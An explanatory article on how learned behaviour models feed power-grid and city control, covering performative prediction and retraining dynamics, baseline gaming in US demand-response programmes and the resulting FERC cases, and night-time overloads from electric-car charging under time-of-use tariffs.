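# Learned models of human behaviour in the control of power grids and cities

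## How a model of human behaviour becomes part of a control system

Electricity networks, road networks and city services depend on predictions of what people will do next. A grid company schedules power stations for the demand it expects the next evening. A city times its traffic lights for the queues it expects at eight in the morning, and sends police patrols and inspectors to the places where it expects trouble. Software now makes many of these predictions. A behaviour model is a rule or statistical model, fitted to past records, that predicts what people will do. A controller is the software or procedure that turns a prediction or a measurement into an action, such as a price, a charging schedule or a signal timing. Together they form a control system that includes people. This creates a difficulty that weather forecasters do not face. A forecast does not change the weather, but drivers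 and electricity customers can change their plans once the system acts on a prediction about them.

### Why a grid needs forecasts

The wires of an electricity grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. A system operator keeps the two in balance. In Great Britain this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which monitors the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. As NESO's *What is frequency?* explains, frequency falls when people draw more power than generators supply and rises when they draw less. Appliances tolerate only small departures from 50 hertz. NESO has to keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of this level and aims to keep it within 0.2.

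Engineers distinguish two kinds of control. A closed loop corrects an action by measuring its result. NESO's Dynamic Containment service, launched in 2020, is a closed loop in which equipment responds to a change in frequency within half a second, whatever the cause. An open loop acts on a prediction alone, as when an operator schedules tomorrow's power stations today. The grid needs both, because the half-second correction can only use equipment that someone arranged in advance. British rules currently base the amount of backup on the largest single source feeding the system, so that the grid can survive suddenly losing that source.

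Cities predict behaviour for a similar reason. Crews, patrols and road space take time to reassign, so a city that waits for a queue to form or a fire to start will respond late. But few city services have a measurement as quick and unambiguous as grid frequency. A police chief has no instrument that shows within half a second that patrols are in the wrong district, so a mistaken prediction can go uncorrected for much longer.

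### From past records to new ones

NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes how past data guides the control of the grid. Forecasters start from weather data and previous years' demand curves, then add predictions of behaviour, such as whether families will go out on a sunny bank holiday weekend or how many television sets will come on for a football final. Machine learning, which finds such patterns automatically in past data, is now best practice for this work, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Short-term forecasting in low-carbon energy systems*. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes how the forecasting team then passes the day's figures to the control room, where engineers compare them with the generation on offer. Companies submit new prices every half hour for producing or consuming more or less, and the engineers choose the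 cheapest combination that keeps the system in balance. Meters record what people used, and later forecasts draw on those readings.

The records are already a slightly distorted picture of behaviour. NESO cannot directly see the small generators on local networks, so a house with solar panels looks to the national control room like a house that uses less electricity when the sun shines. Forecasters have to estimate the hidden generation before they can work out what people are doing.

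In a feedback loop, a system's action changes the behaviour or data on which its next action depends. For a long time, this loop was weak between the grid and households. A forecast that millions of people would boil kettles at half-time did not change how many did so. That is changing as more customers face prices that vary with grid conditions. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a draft for consultation, describes demand as increasingly flexible and price-responsive, and predicts that forecast errors will grow up to 2030 and beyond.

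Traffic predictions already directly affect the traffic they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a research survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a navigation app at the end of a concert. The app predicts the fastest route home. The prediction may be sound for one driver, but a large part of the crowd takes the route, and the road fills until it is no longer the fastest.

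### Three different failures

When a forecast goes wrong, the error by itself does not reveal the cause, and the causes need different remedies.

People's behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the system. This is one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was fitted to and those in which it is used. The Energy Networks Association, the trade body for the network companies, lists a British forecasting project that was started in response to such a shift. Demand used to follow the day of the week and the time of day, but working patterns did not return to what they were before the pandemic, and electric cars came into use. The project is exploring whether anonymised records of vehicle movements can help. Newer or better data is the natural remedy, since the forecast did not cause the change.

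Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts, because people or institutions act on it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, class it as an internal source of distribution shift, unlike external sources such as an ageing population. They distinguish self-fulfilling predictions, which bring about the predicted outcome, from self-negating ones, which prevent it. For example, a bank's prediction that a borrower will default is self-fulfilling if the bank charges a higher interest rate for the risk and the higher payments push the borrower into default. When a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and arranges follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, the prediction is self-negating. Another self-negating case is the rebound peak in electricity demand, in which many customers move their use to the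 same cheap period and create a new peak. Newer data may not correct performative effects, because the new data partly reflect the last prediction.

A system can also act wrongly on a correct forecast. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its owners or the public want. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. If the proxy objective is accuracy, this counts as a success.

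Power grids also rely on proxies, though milder ones. NESO and Ofgem, the British energy regulator, have agreed to judge forecasting by the accuracy of day-ahead forecasts of national demand and wind power, compared with the average of the previous five years. But an error of a given size may cost far more on a winter evening when supply is tight than on a mild afternoon. In its strategy, NESO accepts that the measures will need continual review so that they give the right incentives and reflect value to customers. It also estimates a saving of £2.5 million a month from setting backup power according to how uncertain each forecast is. That saving comes from using forecasts better, so a score for the accuracy of a single predicted number could easily fail to reflect it.

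The failures can occur together. If a utility raises its evening price in the month that offices reopen, evening demand will change, but meter readings alone will not show how much of the change the price caused. To measure the price's effect, the utility needs data from customers who did not face the new price, or prices that vary for reasons unrelated to demand.

### Two older warnings from economics

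Economists encountered the problem of prediction changing behaviour decades before machine learning became widespread. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the use of models fitted to past data to compare untried policies. He argued that the equations in such a model summarise the decisions people find best in their circumstances. A new policy changes those circumstances, and therefore the decisions and the equations. For instance, past data may show that output rises with inflation, because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. But if a government keeps inflation permanently higher, sellers come to expect it, and there is no lasting gain in output.

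Lucas accepted that such models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this success is no evidence about the effects of a new policy. Likewise, a utility's model may predict tomorrow's demand very closely under today's tariff, but that accuracy is little guide to demand under a tariff that customers have never seen. Lucas thought that responses become predictable only when people know and understand the rule they are responding to, and concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will react must explain their policies to them.

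Goodhart's law comes from *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British monetary policy first published in Sydney in 1975. The authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and the paper's reprint (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the law's wording, that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

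Hennessy and Goodhart analyse a modern case in which a forecaster fits a model to honest past data and publishes it. People who want a high score then alter the inputs, at some cost to themselves. If the forecaster ignores this, the scores are too high, and the error grows with the weight the model puts on the inputs people can alter. A forecaster who knows the cost of altering each input can calculate how far people will go and subtract the effect. This makes the scores accurate again, but people still bear the cost of manipulation that no longer benefits them. The correction requires knowing those costs, which a utility seldom does. Such manipulation matters for any scheme that pays customers for using less than a predicted baseline, since a customer can raise the baseline by using more beforehand.

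Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that Goodhart's law can apply without anyone cheating, although the popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, suggests otherwise. The drivers leaving the concert, for example, were only trying to get home.

### What happens when the operator keeps retraining

The usual way to correct an outdated forecast is to refit the model to newer data. If the forecast itself changes people's behaviour, whether refitting helps depends on how strongly they react to it.

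Suppose an operator publishes a forecast f of tomorrow's electricity use, and people respond by using 100 − 0.5f, so they cut back more when the forecast is higher. The operator retrains by forecasting whatever people used the last time. If the first forecast is 0, people use 100. The operator then forecasts 100, and people use 50. The next forecasts are 50, 75 and 62.5, and they eventually settle at about 66.7, the only value at which forecast and use agree. Each forecast is half as far from that value as the previous one, and on the opposite side of it.

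If people react more strongly and use 100 − 1.2f, a forecast of about 45.5 would match actual use, but each round of retraining makes the forecast's distance from that value 1.2 times as large. From a starting forecast of 40, the sequence runs 52, 37.6, 54.9, 34.1, 59.0. Because use can't fall below zero, the swings end in a permanent alternation between 0 and 100. This happens even though the operator fits its model correctly to the latest data at every step.

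In the case that settles, the forecast of 66.7 is accurate, but that level of use may still be undesirable. For example, it would overload a local cable that can carry only 60.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its general form. Write θ for the parameters of a model, which in the example are just the number f. Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, and loss(θ; z) for the model's error on a single data point z. The performative risk is then

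PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ loss(θ; z) ]

where E stands for the average over data points z drawn from D(θ). In words, it is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces. The parameter θ appears twice, once in the error and once in the distribution, whereas ordinary machine learning treats the distribution as fixed. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the models available. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. Repeated retraining takes the data produced by the current model, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, puts it into use, and starts again.

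In the electricity example, the forecast of 66.7 is both stable and optimal because its error is zero. When outcomes involve chance, a stable forecast need not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the published forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra point of forecast adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, which matches the coin's actual rate of heads. The performatively optimal forecast is about 83 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only about 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the loss that somebody chose to measure. An operator that minimised performative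 risk in this way would be exaggerating its forecasts to make people more predictable, and hardly anyone would want a public utility to do that.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. First, the loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, so that each set of data has one best model. Second, the slope of the loss must change at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change. Third, people's reaction to a change in the model must shift the data by at most ε times the size of that change, with ε smaller than γ/β. The distance to the stable model then shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. For squared error in the electricity example, γ/β is 1, which is why retraining converges with a response of 0.5 but not with one of 1.2.

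The guarantee fails if any one of the conditions is not met. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. A grid might respond this suddenly if thousands of devices carried the same instruction to switch on below a certain price.

Retraining can also converge on a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with stronger reactions in which retraining still converges, but to the model with the highest performative risk. An operator would see the updates shrink and could easily mistake this for improvement.

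Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, later proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. It also converged faster in their experiments. This works in the unstable electricity example. If the operator starts with a forecast of 40 and then forecasts the average use of the last two rounds, the next forecasts are 52, 44.8, 41.9, 48.0 and 46.1, and they approach 45.5. The older data damp the swings here, though an engineer worried about changing habits would want to discard them. An operator facing both problems has to balance one against the other.

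Other extensions, which Kehrenberg and colleagues survey, make the theory more realistic for grids and cities. The original version assumes that people finish reacting before the next round of retraining. That may be reasonable for traffic, which can settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, but borrowers may take years to adapt to a bank's new model. Later versions let people respond gradually and give conditions under which retraining still converges. Some allow several organisations to act on the same population, as competing navigation apps do, and the forecasts can then settle or become chaotic. Others assume that people react to a model's outputs, such as a route or a price, rather than to its exact parameters, which almost none of them ever see. This assumption is more realistic and also makes the convergence results easier to apply to neural networks.

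The evidence is mostly mathematical. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on a simulated lender, using real credit records but an assumed rule for how applicants would respond. Most later experiments have the same design, and Kehrenberg and colleagues found very few conducted in the real world. They say this is because an organisation observes only the response to the model it used, and waiting for people to adjust to each new model is slow and expensive. The theory gives good reasons to expect oscillation or a bad equilibrium under stated conditions, but no way to predict how strongly a given city's drivers or a given utility's customers will react.

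If a utility has always charged the same price under the same conditions, its data cannot show how customers would have reacted to another price, however many years of readings it holds. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a lack of coverage. In most cases the utility can fill the gap only by varying its own actions and observing how people respond.

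## Paying customers to use less than a predicted baseline

A meter records what a customer used. It cannot record what the customer would have used otherwise, yet an operator that pays for savings needs that second number. Demand response is a change in electricity use made in answer to a price, a payment or a remote command. When the operator pays for the change, it compares the meter reading with a customer baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used without the demand response event:

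payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, defines demand response as a reduction by customers "from their expected consumption", so the legal definition itself depends on an estimate. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), which settled a case against a paper mill, gives the example of a customer whose baseline for some hour is 19 megawatts. If the customer draws 16 from the grid, it is paid for a reduction of 3. The meter would also read 16 if the customer had never intended to use 19.

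Even a baseline that nobody has manipulated will be too high on some days and too low on others. These errors would roughly cancel if events fell on random days. But in the programmes described here, customers decide when to offer reductions, so they can choose days when the baseline is too high and be paid, at other electricity customers' expense, for reductions they didn't make.

### How two operators calculated it

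Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing*, describe the weekday baseline used by PJM Interconnection, the system operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region. For each hour, PJM took the customer's readings for the same hour on the five most recent non-event weekdays, dropped the lowest and averaged the other four. It went back no further than 45 calendar days. A non-event day was one on which PJM accepted no offer from the customer.

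Leaving event days out of the baseline makes sense, because a customer that cut its use would otherwise lower its baseline and earn less next time. But the exclusion also gives customers some control over which days count toward the baseline.

Customers in New England had more control over their baselines. In 2005 the grid operator, ISO New England, started a Day-Ahead Load Response Program, in which large customers offered to cut their use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on the next working day. Chen and Kleit describe the baseline as a customer's average use over the previous ten days without an accepted offer, however long ago those days were. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against an energy consultancy cites the programme manual and gives a different calculation. The operator averaged the first five business days after a customer joined, then updated the figure daily with a weighted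 average of the old baseline and the new reading. In both accounts, days with an accepted offer did not count and old readings never expired, so a customer whose offers were accepted every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely. Customers could easily do this by making the lowest permitted offer, $50 per megawatt-hour, because the market price was nearly always higher.

### A factory that earns money from its ordinary week

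Chen and Kleit illustrate the problem with an imaginary factory. On Mondays and Tuesdays it makes steel and uses 100 megawatt-hours an hour. From Wednesday to Friday it assembles a ship and uses 60. It offers to reduce its use only on those three days.

Under PJM's rule, the inflated baseline takes a week to build up. In the five weekdays before its first offer, on a Wednesday, the factory has two readings of 100 and three of 60. PJM drops one of the 60s and averages the rest to get a baseline of 80, so the factory already earns credit each hour for 20 megawatt-hours it never saved. PJM then excludes the days with accepted offers from the calculation. By the following Wednesday, the last five non-event weekdays are four steel-making days and one Friday. PJM drops the Friday, and the baseline is 100.

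Suppose the wholesale price is $100 per megawatt-hour. The factory now earns 40 × $100 = $4,000 an hour. With ten event hours a day, that is $40,000 a day and $120,000 a week, without changing its behaviour. The 45-day limit makes no difference, because the factory provides new high readings every Monday and Tuesday.

Until April 2012, the factory would have earned less, because PJM subtracted the generation and transmission parts of the customer's retail price from the wholesale price. If those parts came to $70, the factory would have earned $30 per megawatt-hour, or $36,000 a week. FERC's Order 745, issued in 2011, required operators to pay the full wholesale price. An appeals court struck the order down in 2014, but the Supreme Court restored it in January 2016.

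Chen and Kleit think the factory clearly breaks the rules, because it presents its normal schedule as a response to the market. They concede that a customer whose use varies by only a few per cent would be much harder to judge, since the weather could explain the variation.

### When it pays to waste electricity

A customer can also raise its baseline by using more electricity on the days used to calculate it, whereas the factory only chooses its days. Chen and Kleit take this possibility and two others from Chao (2011). Customers who expect their use to fall have more reason to enrol, and a customer with its own generator can switch between that and the grid, so the meter shows a reduction although the site uses as much as before. Chao and DePillis (2013) also wrote on the theory of baseline manipulation.

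A short calculation shows when deliberate waste is profitable. Let r be the retail price, p the payment per megawatt-hour of reduction, and k the number of event days for every non-event day. If the customer wastes one extra megawatt-hour in a given hour of every non-event day, its baseline for that hour rises by one. The waste costs r on each non-event day and earns p on each of the k event days. It pays if

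k × p > r

With a retail price of $80 and a payment of $30, a customer profits from wasting power only if it has more than 2.7 event days for each non-event day. The factory has only 1.5, so it gains from choosing its days but not from wasting power. With the full payment of $100, the threshold falls to 0.8 and waste becomes profitable too. PJM's time limit caps k, the ratio of event days to non-event days, only loosely, at about 5.4. This is because 45 calendar days include about 32 weekdays, so a customer that needs five non-event days can have 27 event days. New England's rule had no cap.

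Timing matters as well, because today's use affects later baselines. Dynamic programming is a method for solving such chains of decisions by working backwards from the last one. For New England's rolling baseline, let V_t(b) be the most a customer can gain from day t onwards if its baseline is b. Let u(q) be the value to the customer of using q, and w the weight of the newest reading. The customer compares two options and chooses its use q in each:

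- without an event: u(q) − rq + V_{t+1}((1 − w)b + wq)
- with an event: u(q) − rq + p(b − q) + V_{t+1}(b)

On the last event day, an extra megawatt-hour of baseline is worth p, the payment per megawatt-hour of reduction. If the customer makes a successful offer every day, it is worth 2p the day before, and np when n event days remain. The best time to inflate a baseline is therefore during the first five days, each of which has a weight of one fifth. With 130 event days to follow and a payment of $50 per megawatt-hour, using an extra megawatt-hour on one of those first five days returns 130 × $50 ÷ 5 = $1,300, against a retail cost of perhaps $80. The calculation ignores the chance of getting caught.

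### Two paper mills in Maine

Two mills followed almost exactly the strategy this calculation gives. One belonged to Lincoln Paper and Tissue and used about 20 megawatts, partly from its own generators. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln describes the five days in July 2007 that set the mill's baseline. Shortly before 7 a.m. each day, the mill turned one generator down by 3 megawatts, so the power it drew from the grid rose from about 16 megawatts to 19. After 6 p.m. it turned the generator up again. The extra power cost about $10,000. Lincoln then went back to running the generator normally and offered a reduction almost every working day, nearly always at the $50 minimum. ISO New England paid $5,015 for the first day and a total of $445,901 by February 2008. Lincoln kept about 85 per cent, and the rest went to Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled it.

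Lincoln's baseline was mostly frozen, but it fell from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts over the period. Lincoln missed the deadline for offers on five days, and two other offers failed.

Rumford Paper followed the same plan on a larger scale. Competitive Energy Services (CES), a consultancy in Portland, Maine, advised the mill through its managing member, Richard Silkman. During the five baseline days Rumford generated less of its own power, and its draw from the grid rose from 5–10 megawatts to 30–45. Silkman and the mill expected this to cost about $120,000, which he said it could earn back within a week. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day and $3,336,965 in total. FERC found that Rumford never changed its routine to provide a reduction, and CES acknowledged that it had not expected the mill to use less.

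CES denied fraud. It argued that a mill whose purchases swing from hour to hour has no "normal" baseline, and that no rule told customers how to run their generators during the baseline period. It blamed the fixed minimum price for keeping baselines static. It also pointed out that ISO New England had the meter data and, after a generator failure in November 2007, had advised restoring the July baseline. FERC replied that the rule was simple and required customers only to operate as usual. It found that ISO New England had given the November advice without knowing how the mill had produced the July figures.

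Rumford cut its generator's output only in the hours that set the baseline, and replaced it with more expensive power from the grid, which is hard to explain innocently. But CES's argument about the design has some merit, because later readings would have lowered the inflated baseline if the minimum offer had not almost always succeeded.

ISO New England fixed that flaw quickly. In January 2008 it warned participants that some had learned to inflate their baselines, and on 5 February it proposed a higher minimum offer, linked to fuel prices. The minimum rose from $50 on 8 February to $121 on 11 February. Lincoln's last successful offer was on 7 February.

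Recovering the money took far longer. FERC announced a settlement with Rumford in March 2013. According to the Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013), FERC accepted much less than the agreed penalty because the mill was bankrupt. The Portland Press Herald quoted CES as stressing that Rumford had not accepted any of the allegations. FERC set penalties for the other parties that August and went to court in December to enforce them.

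| Party | Payments FERC wanted back | Penalty in 2013 | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $2,836,419 | $10 million, by settlement | $3,036,419 in total, accepted because of bankruptcy |
| Lincoln Paper | $379,016 | $5 million | 2016 settlement for the full amounts, as claims in bankruptcy |
| CES | $166,841 | $7.5 million | 2020 settlement: $708,159 penalty plus the payments |
| Richard Silkman | none | $1.25 million | 2020 settlement: $600,000 penalty |

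Lincoln's officials and consultants denied the allegations and argued that FERC had given no fair notice and had acted too late. In April 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2016) refused to dismiss the cases and moved them to Maine. Lincoln, by then bankrupt, settled that June. It admitted the facts about its generator and its offers but neither admitted nor denied fraud. FERC acknowledged that the company probably could not pay in full.

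CES and Silkman continued to contest the case. In 2013 their spokesman complained to the Portland Press Herald that they had not been able to cross-examine witnesses or review the evidence. In *Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Woodcock in Maine recorded that FERC's rules had kept them and their lawyers out of every deposition except Silkman's. He rejected their argument that the case came too late. They settled in November 2020, almost 13 years after the payments stopped, without admitting or denying a violation, so no court decided whether inflating the baselines was fraud.

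### The stadium lights

On 24 September 2010, PJM declared a grid emergency in Baltimore that would start in two hours. Witnesses then saw the lights come on at Camden Yards, the baseball stadium, although the Orioles had no home game that day. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains why. The stadium's owner, the Maryland Stadium Authority, took part in a PJM emergency programme through Enerwise, an aggregator (a company that controls or sells the flexible demand of many customers together). One of the permitted baseline methods compared electricity use during an emergency with use in the hours around it, so switching on the lights beforehand made the later reduction look larger.

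Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them in May 2009 to turn on whatever they could before an event. They did so before a test that August and before all three emergencies in 2010. That year PJM noticed the odd readings before it settled the payments, and it refused to let Enerwise use the same-day method. Measured by another method, the stadium had still met its commitment of 4.3 megawatts. Neither Enerwise nor the stadium earned anything from turning on the lights in 2010.

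Most of the money in the case related to a different problem. Enerwise had registered the stadium for a reduction that required running two backup generators together, although it knew that this could make them trip off. For the 2009 test, one of its engineers bypassed a sensor to keep them running. Enerwise agreed to return $20,726 in profit plus interest, pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on metering and automatic controls. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

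A same-day baseline reflects that day's weather. But if the operator announces an event two hours ahead, customers may learn which readings will count towards the baseline and can raise it by using more power during those readings. A baseline from earlier weeks is harder to change at short notice, though it can be badly wrong when the weather changes.

### How common is it?

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often customers game their baselines, because they include only the customers someone noticed. Chen and Kleit looked for signs of gaming across a whole area, studying 71 participants around Philadelphia, mostly colleges, businesses and hospitals, from January 2010 to August 2011. The data cover 25,679 participant-hours, each an hour in which PJM had accepted one participant's offer.

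As participants gained experience, their average baseline rose by 15 per cent, while the area's peak demand rose by only 1 to 2 per cent. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of experience, because many small participants left during the first winter, which alone would raise the average. When Chen and Kleit compared each participant with its own past, 1,000 hours of experience was associated with a baseline about 0.9 megawatts higher, or roughly 8 per cent of the average. A regression that also compared participants with one another gave an effect ten times as large, but most of that larger estimate probably reflects differences between big and small customers.

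Chen and Kleit's main test uses the weather. When four hot days are followed by a cool one, wholesale prices are high on the hot days, so a customer who responds to prices should offer reductions then. A customer who waits for the cool day gives up the higher payments, but has a baseline set by days of heavy air conditioning. Chen and Kleit call the cool day a "seemingly unattractive free-money opportunity". They measured the size of this opportunity by how much hotter the baseline days had been than the event hour, counting only degrees above 55.5°F.

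New participants avoided such days, and experienced ones were more likely to make offers on them. Chen and Kleit put the turning point at around 500 hours of experience, or about 40 event days. That figure comes from one of their four models of bidding, and the coefficients in the other three imply 12 to 15 hours, or about one event day. The effect of experience has the same direction in all four models, but it is very unclear from them whether participants learned slowly or knew the trick almost from the start.

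Measured reductions were also larger on these days. In one model, a measured reduction of 20 per cent would have been about 25 per cent if the participant's baseline days had been ten degrees hotter. This effect was not statistically significant in the models that corrected for participants' choice of when to bid.

The evidence that PJM's rule overpaid after hot spells is fairly good, but the evidence that participants planned this is weaker. Chen and Kleit had no bid prices and no meter readings outside event hours, so they could not see whether anyone had wasted electricity to raise a baseline. They acknowledge that experience may also have taught participants how to make real cuts. Their measure of experience counts accepted hours, so the most experienced participants were those who offered most often, perhaps in all weathers. Months with more hours of peak demand also had more demand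 response (a correlation of 0.645), as one would expect if many participants were responding to real shortages.

PJM offered a partial correction by adjusting baselines for temperature when participants asked, but they seldom asked. After a hot spell, the adjustment would have reduced the payments they received.

### Newer disputes over savings that never happened

FERC's recent cases have moved from inflated baselines to more basic questions, such as whether customers knew they had been registered. FERC's list of enforcement actions shows that in December 2024 it set penalties of $26.5 million for the company Ketchup Caddy and Philip Mango, who had registered customers for demand response without their knowledge. Voltus, a larger aggregator, agreed in January 2025 to return $7,080,543 after FERC made a similar allegation, which the company neither admitted nor denied.

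The largest case concerns energy efficiency. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and its related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million, plus interest, after finding that they had collected payments for an efficiency project that did not reduce energy use. As in Maine, the dispute depends on a comparison with what customers would have done anyway, though it did not involve the same kind of baseline fraud.

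### Can the payment be made harder to game?

New England's higher minimum offer made baselines update more often but did not address the first five days, so a customer could still start with an inflated baseline and be paid against it until newer readings brought it down. Chen and Kleit suggest that grid operators may need detailed meter readings from both event and non-event days, but they doubt that monitoring can fully work, because customers know far more about their own operations than grid operators do. Three other remedies change the customer's incentive to inflate the baseline.

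**Self-reported baselines with random selection.** Customers state how much they expect to use, and the operator then calls on a random selection of them. Those it does not call pay a penalty, f, for each megawatt-hour by which their use differs from their report. If the chance of selection is s, overstating by one megawatt-hour earns an average of s × p. If the operator does not call, the customer must either pay the penalty or waste the extra power at the retail price. Honesty pays best when

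s × p < (1 − s) × (the smaller of f and r)

With a payment of $100 and both f and r at $80, lying has an expected gain of $10 and an expected cost of $72 if the chance of selection is 10 per cent. At 50 per cent, the gain is $50 and the cost $40, so lying is profitable. The break-even chance is about 44 per cent. The method is therefore weakest in a serious emergency, when the operator wants to call on everyone. It also penalises honest customers who cannot predict their own use, which could well include a paper mill with erratic purchases.

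**Control groups.** The operator randomly leaves some customers out of each event and uses their average consumption as the baseline for the rest. A household that wastes power beforehand gains almost nothing, because its payment no longer depends on its own past consumption. But the groups have to be large. Suppose household use has a standard deviation of 1.5 kilowatts and the true saving is 0.2 kilowatts. The standard error of the estimated saving is about 0.07 kilowatts with 1,000 households in each group, which is small enough to detect the saving, but 0.21 kilowatts with 100 in each. The method doesn't work for large industrial customers such as paper mills, because there are too few similar ones to form a control group. The operator also has to choose the groups itself, since an aggregator that controlled both could inflate the baseline by raising consumption in the control group.

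Another approach is for the customer to buy its baseline, a fixed quantity of electricity, in advance and sell back whatever it does not use at the wholesale price. Suppose a factory buys 100 megawatt-hours for a given hour at $80 each and uses 60, having spent $3,200 on the 40 it does not need. If the wholesale price is $100, it sells them for $4,000 and makes $800. If the price is $50, it loses $1,200. A factory that overstates its needs therefore risks its own money, provided that it must buy before the wholesale price is known.

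The third remedy removes the need to estimate how much power customers would otherwise have used, and it comes close to the marginal-cost pricing that Chen and Kleit recommend instead of baselines. But it exposes customers to more risk, because one that buys too little must pay the wholesale price for the rest, which could be very high on evenings when the grid is short of power.

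## Electric car charging and new night-time peaks

A time-of-use tariff avoids the baseline problem. The supplier sets prices in advance for different periods of the day, and customers pay for what their meters record. But the supplier still needs a behaviour model to decide which hours should be cheap. It usually picks the night, because past records show that people use little electricity while they sleep.

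Electric cars can make records of past electricity demand a poor guide to future demand. A home charger draws more power than almost anything else in a house, and most owners can schedule charging through an app, often with a setting that favours the cheapest hours. If a supplier sets a low night-time price because it forecasts low demand, the price itself can make the forecast wrong. Once enough owners use the setting, their cars start charging together when the cheap period begins, and an hour that used to be quiet becomes the busiest of the day.

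### Ten cars on one transformer

The neighbourhood transformer, which often serves fewer than a dozen homes, is the equipment most at risk. Suppose one rated at 40 kilowatts supplies ten homes, each with an electric car. Without the cars, the homes together draw 15 kilowatts in the evening and 5 at night. Each car needs 14 kilowatt-hours, which takes two hours on a 7-kilowatt charger.

If electricity costs the same all day, owners plug in when they get home. If they arrive one at a time, every 40 minutes from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m., no more than three cars charge at once, and the load peaks at 15 + 3 × 7 = 36 kilowatts. If the supplier then introduces a cheap rate from midnight to 6 a.m., every car starts at midnight and the load jumps to 5 + 10 × 7 = 75 kilowatts, nearly twice the transformer's rating. At 2 a.m. the load drops back to 5 kilowatts, and the transformer is almost idle for the other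 four cheap hours.

The cars need 140 kilowatt-hours between them, and during the cheap period the transformer could supply 35 kilowatts for six hours, or 210 kilowatt-hours, on top of the homes' other use, so the overload comes entirely from the timing. In practice, few owners charge every night, but six cars charging together are enough to overload the transformer. If each owner charges on three nights in seven, independently of the others, six or more cars will charge together on about 22 per cent of nights.

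Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, explain the problem with a formula that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964 for sizing transformers:

capacity = Σ_i (q̄_i + λ K_i σ_i)

Here q̄_i is the average peak demand of home i, σ_i is how much that demand varies, K_i is how closely its swings coincide with those of the whole group, and λ is a safety margin. A car charger raises σ because it switches a large load on and off. K stays low when neighbours charge at different times and rises when a cheap period starts at the same minute for everyone.

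### A randomised trial in Alberta

Bailey and colleagues measured the effect on 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, working with the distribution company FortisAlberta. An app recorded when each car charged. In July 2023, after several months of monitoring, the researchers randomly assigned the owners to three groups. The control group of 62 cars stayed on a flat price, and its owners heard nothing more. Owners of 70 cars earned a reward of 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., which cut the variable part of their price by about 19 per cent. Owners of the remaining 70 earned the same reward at any hour but let software choose the timing. These owners told the app when they needed the car, and could press a button to charge immediately and forgo that day's reward.

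Electric cars were still too rare in Alberta for ten to share a real transformer, so Bailey and colleagues grouped them on simulated ones. Each day they set each transformer's capacity limit at random between 12 and 24 kilowatts and subtracted the typical use of ten homes. The remainder allowed one to three cars to charge at once. They measured overloads as the energy the cars drew beyond that remainder. The managed group's software received the limits and scheduled the cars to charge in turns.

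The time-of-use reward increased off-peak charging by 54 per cent, as intended, and overloads in peak hours fell by about 70 per cent. But off-peak overloads rose by 133 per cent and became larger than the peak overloads had been before the trial. Managed charging cut peak overloads by about 66 per cent without significantly changing off-peak overloads.

Peak and off-peak periods each covered twelve hours a day, so the estimates can be added. Total overloads rose by about 10 per cent under time-of-use pricing and fell by nearly half under management. The tariff mostly moved overloads from the evening to the night. It had a worse effect on the maximum load, which determines how big a transformer has to be. Compared with the control group, the average maximum was 24 per cent higher under time-of-use pricing and 17 per cent lower under management.

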